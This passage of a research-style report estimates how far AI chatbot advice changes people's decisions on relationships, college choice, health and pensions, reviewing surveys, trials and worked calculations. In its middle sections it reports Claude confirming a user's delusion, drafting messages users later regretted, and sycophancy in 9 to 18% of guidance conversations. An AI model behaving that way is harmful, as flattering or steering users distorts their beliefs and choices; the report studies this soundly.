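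Cheng and colleagues used an AI model to sort 140,834 messages that the 52 users sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and found that the share of oracle requests rose steadily. They also analyzed two public collections of chats. When people in those chats asked about someone's motives or about right and wrong, more than 90% of their requests were for a verdict. When they were choosing what to do, only about 45% of their requests were for a verdict, and the rest were for options or ways to approach the choice. So people often make the final decision themselves, even when they let the chatbot interpret the situation.

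The 52 users aren't typical, because each had had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot and was willing to share their history. The category also includes requests as minor as a plan for the evening. Still, many were uncomfortable with what they learned about themselves, and 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they wanted to.

In a separate experiment, 520 people talked with an AI about a real decision they were unsure about. One group knew this, and the other believed they were talking with another participant. People who knew they were talking to an AI asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% in the other group. This suggests people are more willing to hand a decision to an AI than to a stranger, although the AI posing as a human may also have written replies that invited fewer such requests. Even among people who thought they were talking to another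 participant, about half asked for a verdict at least once.

People also seem to ask for verdicts a little more often when a chatbot has strong opinions, whether or not it agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues reanalyzed 95,405 messages from a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who had randomly assigned people a sycophantic, challenging or balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. None of these results show how often people followed the verdicts.

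### Acting on AI advice in real conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their collaborators. They analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with the AI's, or lead users to hand over decisions and actions that should reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually can't tell from a transcript whether any harm followed.

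Severe cases were rare. The most common kind involved false beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that someone was spying on them. A severe risk of this kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over decisions or actions were rarer still, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. But a moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

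In these conversations, users typically asked Claude for direction and accepted it, though they sometimes pushed back. Some asked "what should I do" at each step of a relationship, and Claude gave them exact messages and told them when to send them. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative, accepted Claude's verdict and ended the relationship.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100, users had adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by confronting people or cutting off relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

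These rates are far below the 75.6% in the UK trial because they measure something different. A user who takes a job on Claude's advice and is happy with it doesn't count, and neither does one who regrets it six months later without returning to the same conversation. The figures are probably a lower bound on how often people act on AI advice against their own values, and they don't measure how often people act on it in general. An AI model graded the cases, and its ratings were usually within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so some of the cases it rated severe may have been only moderate.

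If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a number Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, even a rate of 0.018% would mean 18,000 conversations a day in which someone acted against their own values. Users may not discourage this behavior. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. People usually give these ratings before they have lived with the results of their decisions, so the ratings can't show how they felt about those decisions later.

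## What AI and algorithmic tools have done to college applications

College applications offer the best chance to compare AI advice with human advice. Official records show where students applied, enrolled and graduated, so researchers don't have to ask students what a chatbot persuaded them to do. Researchers have used these records since before ChatGPT existed to study software that shows students admissions data, predicts their chances of admission or reminds them of deadlines.

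### Charts of past admissions

More than 40% of American high school students have access to Naviance, the college-planning website. Its best-known feature is the scattergram, a chart for each college that plots the grades and test scores of earlier applicants from the student's own high school. Green marks show who got in, red marks show who didn't, and dashed lines show the averages for those admitted, but the charts don't recommend any college.

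High schools commonly hide a college's chart until 5 or 10 of their students have applied there, to protect those students' privacy, according to The Hechinger Report's *Two studies find scattergrams reduce applications to elite colleges*. A college with 10 past applicants may therefore have a chart while a similarly popular college with 9 has none. Mulhern (2021), in *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale*, used such cutoffs to separate the effect of seeing a chart from the effect of a college's popularity.

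Students shifted their applications and enrollment toward colleges whose charts they could see. A visible chart made them 20% more likely to apply to a college, according to *How to use Naviance*, a blog post that quotes an earlier draft of the study. For in-state public colleges, it made them 53% more likely to apply and more than twice as likely to enroll. These are relative increases, not percentage points.

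Students with grades just below a college's average line were also 8% less likely to apply there than students just above it. This is good evidence that the lines steered students, because such a small difference in grades must have barely changed their real chances of getting in and shouldn't otherwise affect where they apply. But the study covered only about 8,000 students in one school district.

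*Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching* (Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues, 2023) covers about 70,000 applicants from 220 high schools that adopted Naviance. Students undermatch when they apply only to colleges less selective than their test scores would justify. Among the quarter of students with the highest scores, undermatching rose from 15% in the year before a school adopted Naviance to 24% afterward. The study has no comparison group of schools that never adopted it, so other changes in those years may explain some of the increase. But at 47 Florida schools that all adopted Naviance in the same year, undermatching jumped right afterward.

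PowerSchool, which owns Naviance, told The Hechinger Report that 38% of the applications on its platform go to "reach" colleges, where the student would be lucky to get in, and that this share rises every year. This doesn't refute either study, because the share might have been higher without the charts. Most of the half-dozen counselors the outlet interviewed hadn't noticed strong students being discouraged. An effect on 9 students in 100 would be hard for them to see, since they don't know where those students would otherwise have applied.

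The charts seem to have helped other students. Mulhern found that disadvantaged students responded most, and that seeing charts for in-state colleges made them more likely to attend a four-year college. So the charts raised some students' ambitions and lowered others', although nobody designed them to do either. They may also have led students to overlook colleges without a chart, much as a chatbot's short list can lead someone to overlook colleges that aren't on it.

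### Predicting who will get in

China's admissions system makes it easier to isolate the effect of advice. High school graduates take the national entrance exam, the gaokao, in June. After they receive their scores, they submit a ranked list of colleges and majors, and a government computer assigns places in order of score. There are no essays or interviews, so once students have their scores, advice can affect where they go only by changing their lists.

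*Personalized Advising for College Match* (Ye, 2022) describes a trial with everyone who graduated from high school in Ningxia, a poor province, in 2017. A lottery gave 5,647 students access to expert advisers who used machine learning to predict which colleges would admit each student. Another 5,370 could get a generic application guide, and the remaining 43,038 got neither.

Students who used the machine-assisted advising because of the offer got into colleges whose entrance scores were 0.6 SDs higher. If about 20% of students accepted the offer, as Ye had expected, its average effect would be about 0.12 SDs. The generic guide had no effect. The 0.6 SD gain was about the same as the one Ye had found a year earlier with expert advisers who made the predictions themselves, which took far more work. The two results come from different years, so they don't prove that the two kinds of advising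 are equally good.

The advising changed where students went to college without changing their preferences about majors or types of college. Students mostly became better at judging which colleges would admit them. This is still steering, but few people would object to it, since it helped students get more of what they already wanted.

In a later experiment, Ye asked 2,542 high school graduates to fill out an application for the same imaginary student, then scored their lists against that year's real admissions results. A list produced with machine learning scored higher than all of theirs, so software was already better than students at this part of the task by 2020. In the Ningxia trial, though, a human adviser explained the predictions. Naviance gave students similar information without an adviser, and many of the strongest students aimed too low. The settings differ too much to be sure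 that the adviser caused the difference in results.

### Chatbots that send reminders

Every year, some American students who have accepted a place at college don't show up in the fall, often because they missed a form or a payment. In 2016, Georgia State University tried to reduce this with a text-message assistant called Pounce, which checked university records, texted students about tasks they hadn't finished, and answered common questions automatically. About half of 7,489 admitted students were randomly chosen to receive the messages.

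Among the 1,948 students who had already committed to Georgia State, the messages raised on-time enrollment by 3.3 percentage points, from 84.6%. Pounce therefore helped students carry out a decision they had already made. The messages had no clear effect on students who hadn't committed.

Even the 3.3-point increase overstates how many more people went to college. Among committed students, enrollment at any college rose by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Many of the extra students at Georgia State would probably have gone to another college, and enrollment at two-year colleges fell by 1.3 points. Choosing Georgia State instead may still have helped them, if starting at a four-year college made them more likely to finish a degree.

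*Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026) reports a newer and much longer trial, which followed 8,708 students through four years of college after they entered California State University, Northridge, in 2018 and 2019. A lottery assigned 4,361 of them to receive texts from a chatbot called CSUNny. The university ran an average of 78 message campaigns a year, covering deadlines, financial aid, campus events and encouragement. CSUNny matched students' questions to answers that staff had approved, and passed any it could not match to a person. It did not use generative AI.

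No more than 4% of students opted out of the messages in any year. Mata and colleagues take this as a sign that students valued them, but it is weak evidence because ignoring a text is even easier than opting out. Messages that invited a reply got one from about 5% of recipients on average, though nearly 46% replied to one check-in before a spring semester.

The largest effect was on registering for classes. In the summer of 2018, CSUNny reminded students who hadn't yet registered. About two weeks later, 31.5% of the comparison students had registered, and the rate was 34 percentage points higher among those who got the reminder. By mid-September, 97.7% of the comparison students had registered and the gap was only 2 points, so the reminder mostly got students to register sooner. Another pair of reminders raised registration for a summer preparation program by 11 points and then 20 points.

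None of this led to a measurable difference in grades, credits, staying in college or graduating. By the eighth semester, 67.6% of the comparison students were still enrolled, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about 2.4 percentage points. They also rule out an increase of more than about 2 points in the four-year graduation rate, which was 19%.

This is far below the 7.6-point increase in degrees from Bottom Line's advisors. But those advisors seem to have raised graduation mainly by changing students' choice of college, and the students at Northridge had already chosen. These trials show the effects of automated reminders well, but because neither chatbot was built to help someone decide what or where to study, they are a poor guide to what happens when a student asks ChatGPT which degree to take.

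### How many students now ask AI

Chatbots readily recommend a major, and their recommendations often differ from a human advisor's. *AdvisorX* (2025), a paper about an advising chatbot, describes a test in which Lekan and Pardos surveyed undecided students about their interests and goals and gave the answers to GPT-4. It recommended the same major as the human advisor for a third of the students, so two-thirds would hear a different suggestion if they replaced their advisor with GPT-4. But two human advisors might also disagree often, and a different suggestion doesn't always lead to a different choice.

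In the United States, the main evidence on use is the EAB survey, in which 46% of students said they used AI in their college search and 18% said they dropped a college because of it. EAB works with more than 2,800 institutions, according to its *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), and advises them on recruiting students, so it benefits if colleges believe AI has a large influence.

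The 18% could be a share of all the students surveyed or only of those who used AI. If it covers everyone, about 39% of AI users dropped a college because of AI. If it covers only AI users, about 8% of all students did. Prothero also reports that nearly half of students discovered a college they hadn't known about. If that means half of everyone surveyed, almost every student who used AI must have made such a discovery, so some of the percentages may cover only AI users.

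Dropping a college from a list also matters much less than enrolling in a different one. A student might cross off a college that would have rejected her, or one she would have crossed off a week later after looking up the tuition. Adding a college may matter more, and a third of students said AI had increased their interest in a particular one. Some of the survey's most striking numbers don't measure the effect of advice. For example, 39% said AI was pushing them to consider alternatives to college, but this seems to be mostly because of how they expect AI to affect the job market.

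Chinese families have more reason to use AI, because they have about a week to turn an exam score into a list of college choices. *From Scores to Careers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some provinces now allow up to 112 choices, up from 6 to 10. The researchers studied Quark, a free app owned by Alibaba that estimates a student's chance of admission to each program. In a demonstration for a student in Henan province, it listed 16 colleges that would be hard to get into, 46 realistic ones and 447 safe ones.

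The newest tools do more for applicants. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu offered AI agents for college applications in June 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Caijing's *千问高考志愿填报Agent上线，打破志愿填报信息差* (2026) describes Alibaba's version, which is part of its Qwen chatbot. The agent writes a free report of 15 to 40 pages with a proposed list of colleges and majors. If a student rules out a college or asks for more finance programs, it revises the list. It also gives unprompted advice, such as suggesting that a student focus on one direction when their choices are too scattered.

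The Ministry of Education counted 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 exam, as Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports, but there seems to be no official count of how many used an AI agent. The available numbers measure different things:

- Alibaba issued nearly 13 million AI application reports in 2025, according to Caijing. This probably comes from the company, and one student can request several reports.
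- More than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on June 25, 2025 alone, according to media reports cited by Xinhua.
- iiMedia, a market research company, expected more than 92 million users of AI application tools in 2026 and put the share of candidates who had used AI at 78.4%. Both figures appear in Zhang (2026), in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*.

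The 92 million figure is about seven times the number of people registered for the exam, so it must include parents and other relatives, or count the same person on several apps. The 78.4% figure is closer to what we want to know, but it covers any use of AI to search for universities or draft a list. Most candidates' families probably used AI in some way, but we don't know how many students ended up at a different university because of it.

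In 32 interviews with students, parents and experts, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that parents were the main users of Quark and that students took little part. The tool may therefore change a student's degree by changing what her parents want. The researchers also found consulting agencies that used AI irresponsibly, so a family that pays for a human expert may still get a program's recommendations.

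AI is partly replacing other sources of advice. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) reports that millions of families used AI in 2026 for advice that once came from teachers, relatives and consultants. Private consultants can charge thousands of yuan, so without AI many poorer families would probably have relied on a relative or had no help. AI could therefore influence these families much more than those who would have paid a consultant. Some Chinese education experts worry that students who use the same tools will submit similar lists, according to CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026).

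### Trials that could measure steering

Researchers have registered several trials of AI advice about higher education. They published their plans before they had results, which makes it harder to report only the outcomes that look impressive. The trials vary a lot in how much they can reveal about steering.

| Trial | Planned sample | What researchers compare | From official records | From students' answers or clicks |
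|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 2,000 people aged 19–21 | A chatbot and the national information website | Applications and dropout | Preferred programs, confidence, stress |
| China | 900 gaokao candidates | Information; information and a practice game; both plus AI advice | College that admitted the student | First choice on the list |
| Germany | 15,000 high school students | Three versions of a chatbot | None | Plans now, field of study in September 2027 |
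| Greece | 1,100 high school students | A group given AI recommendations and a control group | None | Programs students say they would list |
| Belgium | 800 high school students | Four chatbot personalities | None | Intention to enroll |
| Six European countries | 525 high school students | The four personalities and a chatbot that discusses summer activities | None | Intention to enroll |

The most informative study is the Danish trial, *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?* (Kohler, 2026). Students rank their preferred programs, use either the chatbot or the website, and then rank programs again. Kohler will also check what they applied for and whether they later dropped out. Because the chatbot draws on the same public information as the website, a difference between the groups would show that getting the information through conversation changes decisions. The trial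 also records whether each student's top choice changed, so it could detect steering even if equal numbers of students move in opposite directions.

The trial won't show how chatbots compare with a counselor or with no advice. Students in the website group can also use ChatGPT at home, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. With about 1,000 students in each group, the trial will often miss effects smaller than about 6 percentage points on an outcome that applies to half of students. Human advisors working remotely raised attendance at recommended colleges by 2.7 points, and the trial could easily miss an effect that small.

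The Chinese trial uses admission records for every participant, but its AI advice is much less realistic. In *The Effect of Simulated College Admissions with AI Advice*, Chen, Jiang and Liu (2026) plan to have two of the three groups play six rounds of a simulated admissions game. One of these two groups also sees advice about the game's made-up colleges in each round. An AI model wrote this advice beforehand, and everyone in the group sees the same text. The trial therefore tests whether students can learn a better strategy from AI advice, not whether they follow AI suggestions about real universities.

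The main statistical test could also be positive even if the AI adds nothing. It looks for a steady improvement across three groups, which get information, the game, or the game with AI, so a benefit from the game alone could produce a positive result. In a pilot with 109 students, the game alone improved the quality of the college that admitted them by about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference between the two groups that played the game is a better measure of what the AI contributes.

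In the German trial described in *AI and Study Choice* (Hertweck et al., 2026), all students can ask a chatbot questions. One of the three groups also gets unrequested information about the fields they mentioned, and another gets it about both those fields and specific degree programs. Because every group has the chatbot, the trial can show whether unrequested information changes students' plans, but not whether using a chatbot does. With 5,000 students in each group, it could detect differences of about 3 percentage points in what they end up studying, if most of them answer the 2027 survey.

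The Greek trial, by contrast, measures what students say right after seeing recommendations. In *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications*, Monachou (2026) asks students for up to five preferred programs before and after, which is a good way to see whether their lists change. But a student who adds a program to this list may leave it off her real application, just as many of the extra score reports that ACT-takers sent to colleges did not lead to applications.

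The only results published so far seem to come from Belgium. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an AI-Based Guidance Tool for Post-Secondary Planning*, De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez (2025) planned to compare neutral, friendly, mentoring and storytelling chatbots. They hoped to recruit 800 students from migrant backgrounds but recruited 163. The registration for the follow-up trial, *Correcting Asymmetry of Information* (Polanco-Jimenez and colleagues, 2026), reports that the friendly chatbot cut the share of students who quit before the final survey by 13.5 percentage points. But students who used the warmer chatbots reported being less clear about their plans after the conversation than those who used the neutral one.

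The registration doesn't report the effect on students' intention to enroll, which was the main outcome. Even if it did, the difference in quitting would complicate the comparison. Unenthusiastic students who would have quit with a neutral chatbot may stay in the study with a friendly one, making the friendly chatbot look worse at encouraging people to enroll. The follow-up adds a group that chats about summer activities, so it can at least test whether talking to AI about higher education changes students' intentions.

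## An estimate of AI's influence, assumption by assumption

No published trial seems to show how many people end up with a different degree, job or pension because they asked a chatbot. The measured effects of human advisors can supply a rough figure, but only if four things are true:

1. Human advisors change major decisions by a few percentage points, and by more when they give intensive help.
2. AI does the parts of an advisor's job that produce those effects.
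3. People heed AI about as much as they heed a human advisor.
4. AI advice adds to the advice people already get, instead of just replacing it.

If all four hold, AI already changes its users' decisions about as much as human advisors change their clients'. The fourth matters in a different way from the rest, because a student who asks a chatbot instead of a good counselor may end up worse off than before. The formula for a whole population therefore has to subtract what people lose:

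population change = reach × (effect of AI advice − share of users who lose other advice × effect of that advice)

Reach is the share of people facing a decision who consult AI about it. The effects of AI and of the advice it replaces are both measured against having no advice. Suppose half of all students consult AI, and it raises their college enrollment by 6 percentage points. If 40% of these students skip a counselor who would have raised their enrollment by 5 points, the missed counseling reduces the gain among all AI users by 2 points. The net gain is 4 points among AI users and 2 points among all students.

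This is a net figure, so people steered in opposite directions cancel out, and the estimates below can only understate how many decisions change.

The claim about human advisors has the best support, but "a few points" describes only the programs that worked. A better school counselor raised four-year enrollment by about 2 points, remote advisors raised attendance at recommended colleges by 2.7, and Bottom Line raised degree completion by 7.6. Several other programs had no measurable effect. The choice of which program to compare AI to can therefore matter more than all the other assumptions.

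### Which parts of the job AI can do

AI is good at giving information. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it in a live text chat with either ChatGPT or another participant, while others had no discussion. ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from the human advisors. It was also more likely to share facts about the charity and to give reasons for its recommendation.

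How useful the information is depends on the question. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes a study in which de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice, then simulated the lives of people who followed the answers. The advice was mostly sound and often covered things people had not asked about. For example, 83% of the answers discussed keeping money within easy reach, which only 6% of users had mentioned. But people who knew little about finance described their situation less fully, and their simulated counterparts, who followed the resulting advice, were nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. A good counselor asks about what a student leaves out. Students with the least help at home gained the most from counselors, and they may get the least from a chatbot.

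Encouragement is harder to judge. In the donation experiment, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisors. In Seattle, navigators persuaded families to try a move they had given up on, and that seems to have helped in a way that affirming their plans would not. Similarly, a student who says she isn't college material needs someone to disagree with her. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where the user didn't push back and in 18% of those where the user did.

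People already use chatbots for paperwork. ChatGPT users ask 1.6 to 1.9 million questions about health insurance a week, and some use it to appeal denied claims, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). The H&R Block experiment showed that help with forms can have a large effect, but in that experiment a tax preparer and software did most of the paperwork. A chatbot can explain every line of an aid form and still leave the family to find the documents and submit the form. No trial seems to have tested a chatbot that helps families complete an aid form.

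Recommendation letters and fee waivers don't carry over from human advisors to AI. AI can draft a letter, but colleges want one from someone who knows the student and will sign it.

Accountability mostly doesn't carry over either, since an ordinary chatbot doesn't detect when a student stops asking. The reminder chatbot at Northridge didn't get more students to graduate, but this is only weak evidence against an effect of accountability, because an automatic text is much easier to ignore than an advisor the student will meet again.

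AI can perform perhaps half of an advisor's functions. Nobody knows whether those functions produce most of an advisor's effect or very little of it, because the trials tested whole programs rather than individual functions.

### Whether people heed AI as much as a person

The best way to test this is to give people identical advice and vary who they think it came from. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, came close to this with 130 customers at two branches of a German savings bank. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 of the researchers' money in each of ten personal loans, then saw advice and decided again. A lottery determined whether the advice came from an AI system or from a banker who had used it. The two sources gave the same advice on four of the loans. Customers' final decisions on those loans matched the advice 79.2% of the time when it came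 from the banker and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone.

Customers would have made some of the recommended decisions without the advice, so the ratio of the two match rates, 68.3/79.2 or 86%, overstates AI's influence relative to a banker's. If half of all decisions would have matched the advice anyway, as they would if customers had tossed a coin, the banker's advice changed about 29 decisions in every 100 and the AI's about 18. On that assumption, AI has about 63% of the banker's influence.

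The sample was small, and the experiment took place in 2021 with a system built to predict loan defaults, so it may be weak evidence of how people treat a modern chatbot. But the reason for the gap may still apply. Customers followed the banker's advice just as closely whether or not they knew the banker had used AI, and a follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people feel more at ease but didn't make them think the advice was better.

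Studies of medical advice also find that people prefer a human source, usually by a small margin. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults the same advice to a fictional patient and told them it came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.36 for the nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Ratings differed more between advice that fit common sense (3.40) and advice that went against it (3.12).

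In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as 0.28 SDs less reliable when it was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. Adding a human to the AI label didn't help, which conflicts with the result from the bank. Perhaps people are more reassured by a banker who backs the advice than by a label that mentions a human.

The preference for humans seems to have been stronger in high-stakes hypothetical decisions. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a 2021 study in which people imagined having a tumor that might spread, and chose between immediate surgery and waiting a year. They moved further toward a human expert's advice than toward an AI's, whichever option the advice favored. They did the same when deciding whether to sell shares in oil companies.

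For everyday tasks, labeling advice as AI rather than human may make no difference to its influence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reexamines data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who gave people identical advice labeled as human or AI, and finds that people revised their answers about equally under both labels.

Part of AI's disadvantage may also come from how it writes. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same financial recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, and varied the source label separately. Style affected people's judgments of the advice more broadly than the label did, and people most often preferred the planner's style even with no label. A company could give its chatbot that style without improving its advice. The 285 participants said whether they would be comfortable following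 the advice, but they didn't have to act on it.

Maier and colleagues found the opposite preference. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisor (by 0.92 SDs) and its advice as more convincing, probably because the human advisors were other participants with no expertise. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. People's initial preferences accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations, so neither kind of advisor can have changed many people's donations by much.

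AI seems to have somewhat less influence than a professional but at least as much as a stranger. No study here compares it with a parent or a close friend, whose advice on a marriage or a move probably counts for more than a professional's or a stranger's.

### How many people ask AI

Estimates of reach vary widely, mainly because surveys measure different things. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a 2026 Gallup study in which three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those, or about 13.5% of all adults, had asked AI. Kapadia and colleagues cite a J.D. Power survey of 4,000 consumers in which 51% had used AI for financial "advice or information". The second figure probably includes people who asked what an index fund is, so it is too high for estimating how many people get help with a decision.

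More than a third of Americans have used AI for career decisions such as whether to relocate, according to a university survey described in *A quarter of Gen Zers have followed ChatGPT's career advice* (Coacci, 2025). Nearly a fifth said AI had introduced them to a career they had never considered. The article doesn't explain how the university chose its respondents, and it groups choosing a career with preparing for interviews, so this is a weak estimate.

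The data on health are better. The health policy research organization KFF (2026) found that 32% of American adults had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year. A Pew survey reported by PBS found that about 2 in 10 get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. In KFF's June poll, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

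For relationships and other personal matters, Maier and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll in which nearly one in five Britons turned to AI for personal advice. In a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that about 6% sought guidance on what the user should do in their own life. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

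OpenAI classifies 49% of ChatGPT messages as "asking", but that category includes requests for facts, which Anthropic excluded from its much lower figure for advice. Neither figure measures reach, the share of people who consult AI about a decision, because one person choosing a career may have forty conversations about it and another may have none. We have to rely on surveys to estimate reach.

### What AI advice replaces

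In a Gallup poll reported by ThinkAdvisor (2025), 43% of American adults turned to friends and family for financial advice, 41% to professional advisors and 36% to financial websites. In the 2026 Gallup study, the figures were 35% for family, 23% for friends and 32% for professionals. Comparing the two can't show a decline caused by AI, because the 2026 percentages cover only people who had sought guidance in the past year, and the categories are different.

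The 2026 study suggests that AI is usually one source among several. The shares for its six sources add up to 207%, so the average person who sought guidance used about two of them. People who felt financially stressed were somewhat more likely to have used AI (21%) than those who felt financially secure and fulfilled (15%). Only 14% of the stressed group had used a professional advisor, compared with 60% of the fulfilled group, so most of the stressed group had no professional for AI to replace.

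Health is similar. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine, both far more than had asked AI. Among people who asked AI about their physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider about it. Many of the other 42% had probably asked about something minor, so they weren't all replacing a doctor with a chatbot. But 19% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

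In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned trying another source, such as a friend or a professional. The researchers point out that transcripts can't show who the rest would have asked, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

For college choices, it is not even clear what counts as replacing one advisor with another, because parents use AI too. EAB (2026) surveyed more than 2,500 parents of high school students and found that 57% had used AI to evaluate colleges for their children. A student who asks her mother instead of a chatbot may therefore still get the chatbot's suggestions. Surveys of students will not capture this indirect influence, nor will trials that withhold AI only from the student.

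AI seems to add to professional advice more often than it replaces it, at least for money and health. It is more likely to replace web searches and conversations with friends. Losing a web search probably does little harm, but we know almost nothing about how much friends and relatives improve the decisions people ask them about.

### Switching every student to a different model

The three estimates below are illustrations meant to show which assumptions matter most. Each gives the number of people affected in a population of 100,000.

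Imagine that every student who uses AI to look into colleges switched to a model whose advice was better by one counselor SD. EAB puts reach at 46%, and Mulhern's original estimate of the SD for four-year enrollment is 1.7 points:

0.46 × 1.7 ≈ 0.8 points

About 780 more students in every 100,000 would enroll at a four-year college, or 780 fewer if the new model were worse by the same amount. This estimate does not need to subtract anything for lost advice, because these students already use AI and only the model changes.

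The weakest input is the 1.7, because nobody has shown that AI models differ as much as counselors do. The estimate falls to about 200 students if they differ by only a quarter as much, and rises to about 1,600 if the new model is better by two counselor SDs. Counselors differ partly in how they handle discipline, fee waivers and letters, none of which vary between chatbots. But a counselor's influence is limited by how often students visit, and some students consult a chatbot every day.

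The pension experiment in South Korea is another way to check the number. Two OpenAI models were given the same information about the same eleven products, and one recommended an aggressive portfolio while the other recommended a conservative one. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of the two recommendations. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* reports that about 37% of the difference between the recommended portfolios showed up in participants' final portfolios. So recommendations from two models can differ a lot, even when the same company made both, and much of that difference can carry over into users' decisions.

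If differences in college advice passed through to students' decisions at the same rate, two models would need to give different advice to only 5 students in 100 to produce a 1.7-point difference in enrollment. But people can change a hypothetical portfolio in a minute, while enrolling takes months and depends on grades and money. If only 5% of the difference in advice passed through, the models would need to give different advice to 34 students in 100.

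Researchers could measure how often models disagree, but asking each model the same question may give a misleading result. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised real people, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. Two models that give very different answers in a test might therefore give much more similar advice to the same person.

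One model can also give different people different advice. De Silva and colleagues found that AI recommended fewer stocks to women than to men even when their requests were otherwise identical. Differences in how men and women phrased their requests also affected the advice, which overall would leave women nearly $60,000 poorer by retirement. For some decisions, how a person asks may matter more than which model they use.

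### AI as a light advising program

The closest human equivalent to a chatbot is probably the remote advising that Gurantz and colleagues tested on high-achieving students. It raised attendance at colleges with high graduation rates by about 6.1 points among students who used it. Suppose that AI reaches 46% of such students, and that it has 63% of a human's influence, as in the coin-toss reading of the bank experiment:

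0.46 × 0.63 × 6.1 ≈ 1.8 points

That is about 1,800 students in every 100,000. If people heed AI as much as they heed a human advisor, the estimate rises to 2.8 points, close to the human program's effect across everyone offered it.

This calculation subtracts nothing for lost advice, because the trial's result already accounts for whatever advice students gave up when they got a remote advisor. If AI replaces more advice than that, the estimate falls. Suppose half of the users would otherwise have had a human advisor as good as the ones in the trial. Those users lose 6.1 points and gain about 3.8, so the average gain among all users is 3.8 − 0.5 × 6.1, or about 0.8 points. Across all students, the average gain is 0.4 points. The gain disappears if 63% of users lose such an advisor, and if all of them do, attendance at these colleges falls by about 1 point.

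Few students have an advisor like that to lose, so the higher estimates seem more plausible for now. They could become less plausible if schools respond to AI by hiring fewer counselors. In that case, even students who never use a chatbot could be worse off, and the formula would need another term for them.

The other doubtful assumption is that a chatbot can do everything the remote advisors did. If half of their effect came from students knowing that a person would check on them, the 1.8 points would fall to 0.9.

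### An agent that acts unless told not to

Suppose an AI agent enrolls its user in a workplace pension unless the user objects. About 13.5% of adults have asked AI for financial guidance in the past year. They would have to give the agent permission to act, and the best available guess at how many would do so is the 11% of parents who joined the school alert service when signing up was simple. Automatic enrollment raised pension participation by 37 points in Madrian and Shea's original study:

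0.135 × 0.11 × 37 ≈ 0.55 points

In a population of 100,000 employees, about 550 more would join a pension plan. This result depends almost entirely on the 11% who give permission. If only 1% do, as with the standard sign-up for the alerts, about 50 more people would join. If the company switches the feature on for everyone who uses its AI for financial guidance, and 95% leave it on, about 4,700 more would join. The company's choice of default might therefore have a larger effect than any decision the user or the agent makes.

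These numbers apply only where employees have to sign up themselves, because an agent adds nothing if the employer already enrolls people automatically. They also count people who join rather than money saved, and much of the extra saving may later disappear, as it did in the pension studies. An agent that applied to colleges by default might achieve even less, since direct admission increased applications but not enrollment.

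| Case | Estimate | People per 100,000 | Weakest input | People per 100,000 if it varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
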